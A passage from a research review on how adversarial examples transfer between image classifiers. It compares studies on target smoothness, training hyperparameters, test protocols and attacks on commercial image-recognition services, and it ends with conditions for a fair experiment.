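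One attack, LGV, was an exception to the rule about matching. Using the most robust substitute, it raised the error of ordinary CIFAR-10 targets by 89.5 points, while no other attack raised it by more than 27. Before attacking, LGV trains the substitute further at a high learning rate. Fenaux and colleagues suspect that this undoes the robust training, which would mean the substitute was effectively undefended by the time the attack began.

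### Changing the smoothness of the target

*Tuning for Two Adversaries* controls smoothness indirectly, through four ordinary training settings: learning rate (the size of each weight update), momentum (how much of the previous update carries over), batch size (the number of images used for each update) and weight decay. The table gives the direction of change the paper reports as helpful against each kind of attack.

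| Setting | Default | Range tested | Helps against transfer | Helps against queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.1 | 0.0001 to 0.4 | Lower | Higher |
| Weight decay | 0.0005 | 0.000001 to 0.01 | Lower | Higher |
| Momentum | 0.9 | 0.8 to 0.99 | Lower | Lower |
| Batch size | 128 | 32 to 2,048 | Larger | Smaller |

The main targets were ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. The transfer attack used ten substitutes of various architectures, all trained with the default settings. The query-based attack was Square, limited to 500 queries per image. Both attacks had an L-infinity budget of 8/255. The next table shows how the learning rate affected the percentage accuracy of single networks. Only the learning rate was varied on ImageNet.

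| Learning rate | CIFAR-10: clean | Under transfer | Under queries | ImageNet: clean | Under transfer | Under queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 83 | 48 | 13 | – | – | – |
| 0.001 | 89 | 31 | 20 | 47 | 20 | 12 |
| 0.01 | 93 | 1 | 22 | 65 | 14 | 30 |
| 0.1 | 95 | 0 | 26 | 69 | 11 | 34 |
| 0.4 | 93 | 0 | 26 | 67 | 11 | 31 |

Lower learning rates made CIFAR-10 networks much harder to fool with transferred attacks but easier to fool with query-based attacks. The effects on ImageNet were in the same direction, but robustness to transferred attacks rose by only about 9 points and clean accuracy fell by 22 points.

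The paper's headline gains of 64% against transfer attacks and 28% against query attacks are percentage-point differences between the best and worst learning rates. Both come from a system that averages the outputs of three networks, each trained on a separate third of the data. The query results for single networks are noisy. The default configuration appears in four of the paper's experiments, with accuracies under the Square attack of 26, 28, 29 and 34%, so differences of a few points are weak evidence of a real effect.

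Splitting the training data had a larger effect than any of the four settings had on a single network. With the default learning rate, seven networks trained on separate parts of CIFAR-10 kept 63% accuracy under the transfer attack, compared with 0% for seven networks each trained on the full training set. Splitting the data lowered clean accuracy by about ten points.

### Why rough targets resist transfer

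To confirm that the learning rate changes smoothness, *Tuning for Two Adversaries* measured the curvature of the loss on 100 CIFAR-10 images. Curvature increased as the learning rate fell, but median gradient similarity with a substitute trained at the default rate also dropped, from about 0.25 to nearly 0. The mismatch in gradients, rather than the curvature itself, could therefore explain the resistance to transfer.

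The paper's theoretical argument doesn't settle this. The paper adapts the upper bound from *TRS* and claims that the bound falls as the target becomes less smooth. In the formula, however, higher curvature makes the denominator smaller and the bound larger, so the bound can fall only if gradient similarity drops enough to compensate.

A rough target can resist transferred attacks and still be vulnerable to other attacks. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* reports no white-box accuracy for its targets, so the closest available check is its query attack, Square. At a learning rate of 0.0001, the CIFAR-10 network classified 83% of images correctly before the Square attack and 13% after it. Adversarial examples therefore existed within the budget for at least 70% of the images, and the transfer attack missed many of them. A white-box attack would probably find nearly all of them, since ordinary networks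 keep almost no accuracy under PGD at this budget.

The protection may also depend on the attacker using the default settings. An attacker who trained substitutes with a low learning rate might recover some of the lost gradient similarity. The experiments don't test this, but the results of Fenaux and colleagues suggest that matching the target's training can matter a lot. Matching might still fail here if rough networks have little in common even with one another.

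### The proposed compromise

Because the two attacks favour opposite settings, *Tuning for Two Adversaries* searched for a compromise with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best configurations found so far. It tried 100 configurations for each system, seeking to raise both clean accuracy and the lower of the two robust accuracies. The table shows results for the chosen CIFAR-10 systems, in per cent. The figures for adversarial training were calculated from the differences the paper reports.

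| System | Clean | Under transfer | Under queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, default settings | 95 | 0 | 26 to 34 |
| One network, tuned | 87 | 51 | 30 |
| Seven networks, full data, tuned | 90 | 47 | 46 |
| Five networks, separate data, tuned | 87 | 62 | 44 |
| Three networks, separate data with uneven classes, tuned | 90 | 51 | 47 |
| Adversarial training | 86 | 69 | 68 |

For the single network, the search kept the learning rate near 0.13 but raised the batch size to 1,024 and cut weight decay to about 0.00002. These changes raised accuracy against transfer attacks by 51 points without reducing accuracy against query attacks. Clean accuracy was 8 points lower than with the default settings. The paper reports a loss of 5 points because it compares the tuned network with the average over all the settings tried.

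Tuning shortened training from an average of 186 epochs to as few as 41, while adversarial training can take up to 40 hours on a graphics processor. But adversarially trained networks resisted both attacks better than any of the tuned systems, with clean accuracy only 1 to 4 points lower. Adversarial training also normally lowers curvature, so a target doesn't have to be rough to resist transfer from ordinary substitutes. The evidence supports the claim that rougher targets resist transfer better, but only for networks without adversarial training.

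### How a test protocol can overstate transfer

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* that the usual way of testing transfer attacks exaggerates their success. Many papers use an L-infinity budget of 16/255 and count any wrong label as a success. A perturbation that large may damage the image's content, so that many models misclassify it without sharing a specific weakness.

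To show how much the protocol matters, Wang and colleagues used an ordinary ResNet-50 to compute attacks on three other ordinary ImageNet models (ConvNeXt-B, ViT-B and Swin-B). They repeated the test with a smaller perturbation budget, and then with targeted attacks, which are unlikely to succeed through random damage to the image. OPS transforms the image in various ways while computing the attack, and AWT is Chen and colleagues' weight-tuning method. The table gives average transfer rates in per cent.

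| Attack | Any wrong label, 16/255 | Any wrong label, 4/255 | Chosen label, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 6.2 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| AWT | 50.2 | 8.1 | 0.0 |
| OPS | 71.9 | 14.3 | 11.7 |

At 4/255, all three attacks still fooled the substitute on more than 96% of images, so the lower transfer rates don't come from a failure to attack the substitute. The targeted result for AWT is less informative, because that attack produced the chosen label on only 13.6% of images even on its own substitute.

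These results show that transfer rates at different budgets are not comparable, but they don't show how much of the 71.9% comes from damage to the image. Genuine transfer should also fall as the budget shrinks, because a smaller perturbation crosses fewer decision boundaries. Perturbation size alone can't explain the high rates, because PGD had the same budget of 16/255 and fooled the targets on only 6.2% of images. A better control would apply each perturbation to a different image. Any errors that remained would not depend on tailoring the attack to the image.

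The choice of substitute mattered as much as the choice of attack. At 16/255, plain PGD from an adversarially trained Swin-B fooled four ordinary models on an average of 78.5% of images. Wang and colleagues treat this as further evidence that the protocol is too permissive. The result also fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that low curvature matters more at larger budgets. It may help explain why defended substitutes did poorly against ordinary ImageNet models at 4/255 in Fenaux and colleagues' tests. But the substitute's architecture changed along with its training, so robustness may not be the only cause of the gain.

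A shared architecture didn't guarantee that attacks would transfer. At a perturbation budget of 4/255, PGD examples from an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on 0.4% of images, and examples from the adversarially trained model fooled the ordinary one on 5.6%.

The results also depend on which examples count as successes. Wang and colleagues used only images that every model in a comparison classified correctly before the attack. Fenaux and colleagues used all the test images, and their "accuracy degradation" is the target's total error rate. Their strongest attack on defended ImageNet models produced a degradation of 36.5%, but these models already misclassified 28.3% of the unaltered images, so the attack added about 8 percentage points.

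A low transfer rate may also reflect a robust target, so Wang and colleagues divide it by the success rate of a white-box attack on the same target. For example, PGD examples from the robust Swin-B fooled a robust ViT-B on 13.6% of images, while a white-box attack succeeded on 42.0%, giving a ratio of about a third. This ratio is useful for comparing targets, but a weak white-box attack would make it too high.

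### Commercial services and the search for a rule

In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) attacked image services run by Google, Amazon, Baidu and Alibaba to look for a rule for choosing substitute models. They tested 180 combinations of substitute, training method and attack, with 200 images per combination for each of two tasks. The tasks were to recognise objects from ten ImageNet classes and to classify the gender of people in photographs.

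Mao and colleagues found no substitute architecture that was consistently best. VGG-16 was about 8 points better than shallower and deeper versions of the same design, but ResNets of three depths did equally well on the object task. Adversarial training of the substitute raised the error rate by about 1 point on objects and lowered it by about 2 points on gender. For ResNet substitutes on the object task, the choice of service accounted for 65% of the variation in error rates and the choice of attack for another 24%. Pretraining, data augmentation and adversarial training together added only about 1%. They concluded that finding a good substitute takes trial and error.

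This is weak evidence against an effect of smoothness. They didn't measure how smooth the substitutes were. On the object task, they retrained only the last layer of the pretrained networks, so adversarial training left almost the whole network unchanged in half of the ResNet settings. In the other half, the networks were trained on only about 4,000 images.

Their results support the concern about large perturbations. Without using gradients, they randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by 0.1, or about 25/255, and tried up to 1,000 patterns until one fooled the substitute. These images produced error rates of 39.1% on Google, 36.7% on Baidu, 25.4% on Alibaba and 16.5% on Amazon. On every service, the error rate was higher than the average for the attacks from ResNet substitutes.

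The L2 length of the perturbation correlated with the error rate at more than 0.8, compared with at most 0.41 for its L-infinity size. Two attacks with the same L-infinity budget can therefore differ in success because one uses more of that budget. This may explain why single-step FGSM, which uses the full budget, did about 7 points better than PGD on these services. Mao and colleagues suggest instead that iterative attacks rely too much on details of the substitute.

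Success is also harder to define on commercial services, because they return several labels with confidence scores. Mao and colleagues counted an error when no label matching the correct class scored above a threshold of 50% for Google and Amazon and 10% for the other two. An attack could therefore cause an error by slightly lowering the correct label's score. A targeted attack could also succeed without causing an error, because the correct label and the attacker's chosen label could both appear. On Alibaba, the average targeted rate (9.7%) was higher than the error rate (6.4%). The same effect may explain the puzzling targeted rates on Amazon reported by Zhang and colleagues.

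### What a fair test must hold fixed

These problems suggest six conditions for a test of whether smoothness itself changes transfer:

1. The substitutes should have similar accuracy on unaltered images. Their accuracy under attack should also be matched where possible, since a smoother network often differs in both.
2. They should share an architecture, including the choice of activation and batch normalisation. Any effect then needs confirming on other architectures.
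3. They should learn from the same images, and the target from separate ones. If the target's smoothness is being varied, its training data must stay the same too.
4. The perturbation budget should be the same for every substitute, with the L2 length reported even when the limit is in L-infinity. Results at several budgets would show whether a ranking depends on size.
5. The attack should be equally strong on every substitute. This requires enough steps for the loss to stop rising, and a report of how often the attack fools the substitute itself.
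6. Every rate should use the same images, all classified correctly by every model before the attack. It should also count failures on the substitute in the same way throughout.

Within these limits, researchers would vary one measured quantity, such as the curvature or the product bound, over many levels and train several networks at each level. Comparing only a smooth network with a rough one would miss any peak at the levels between them.
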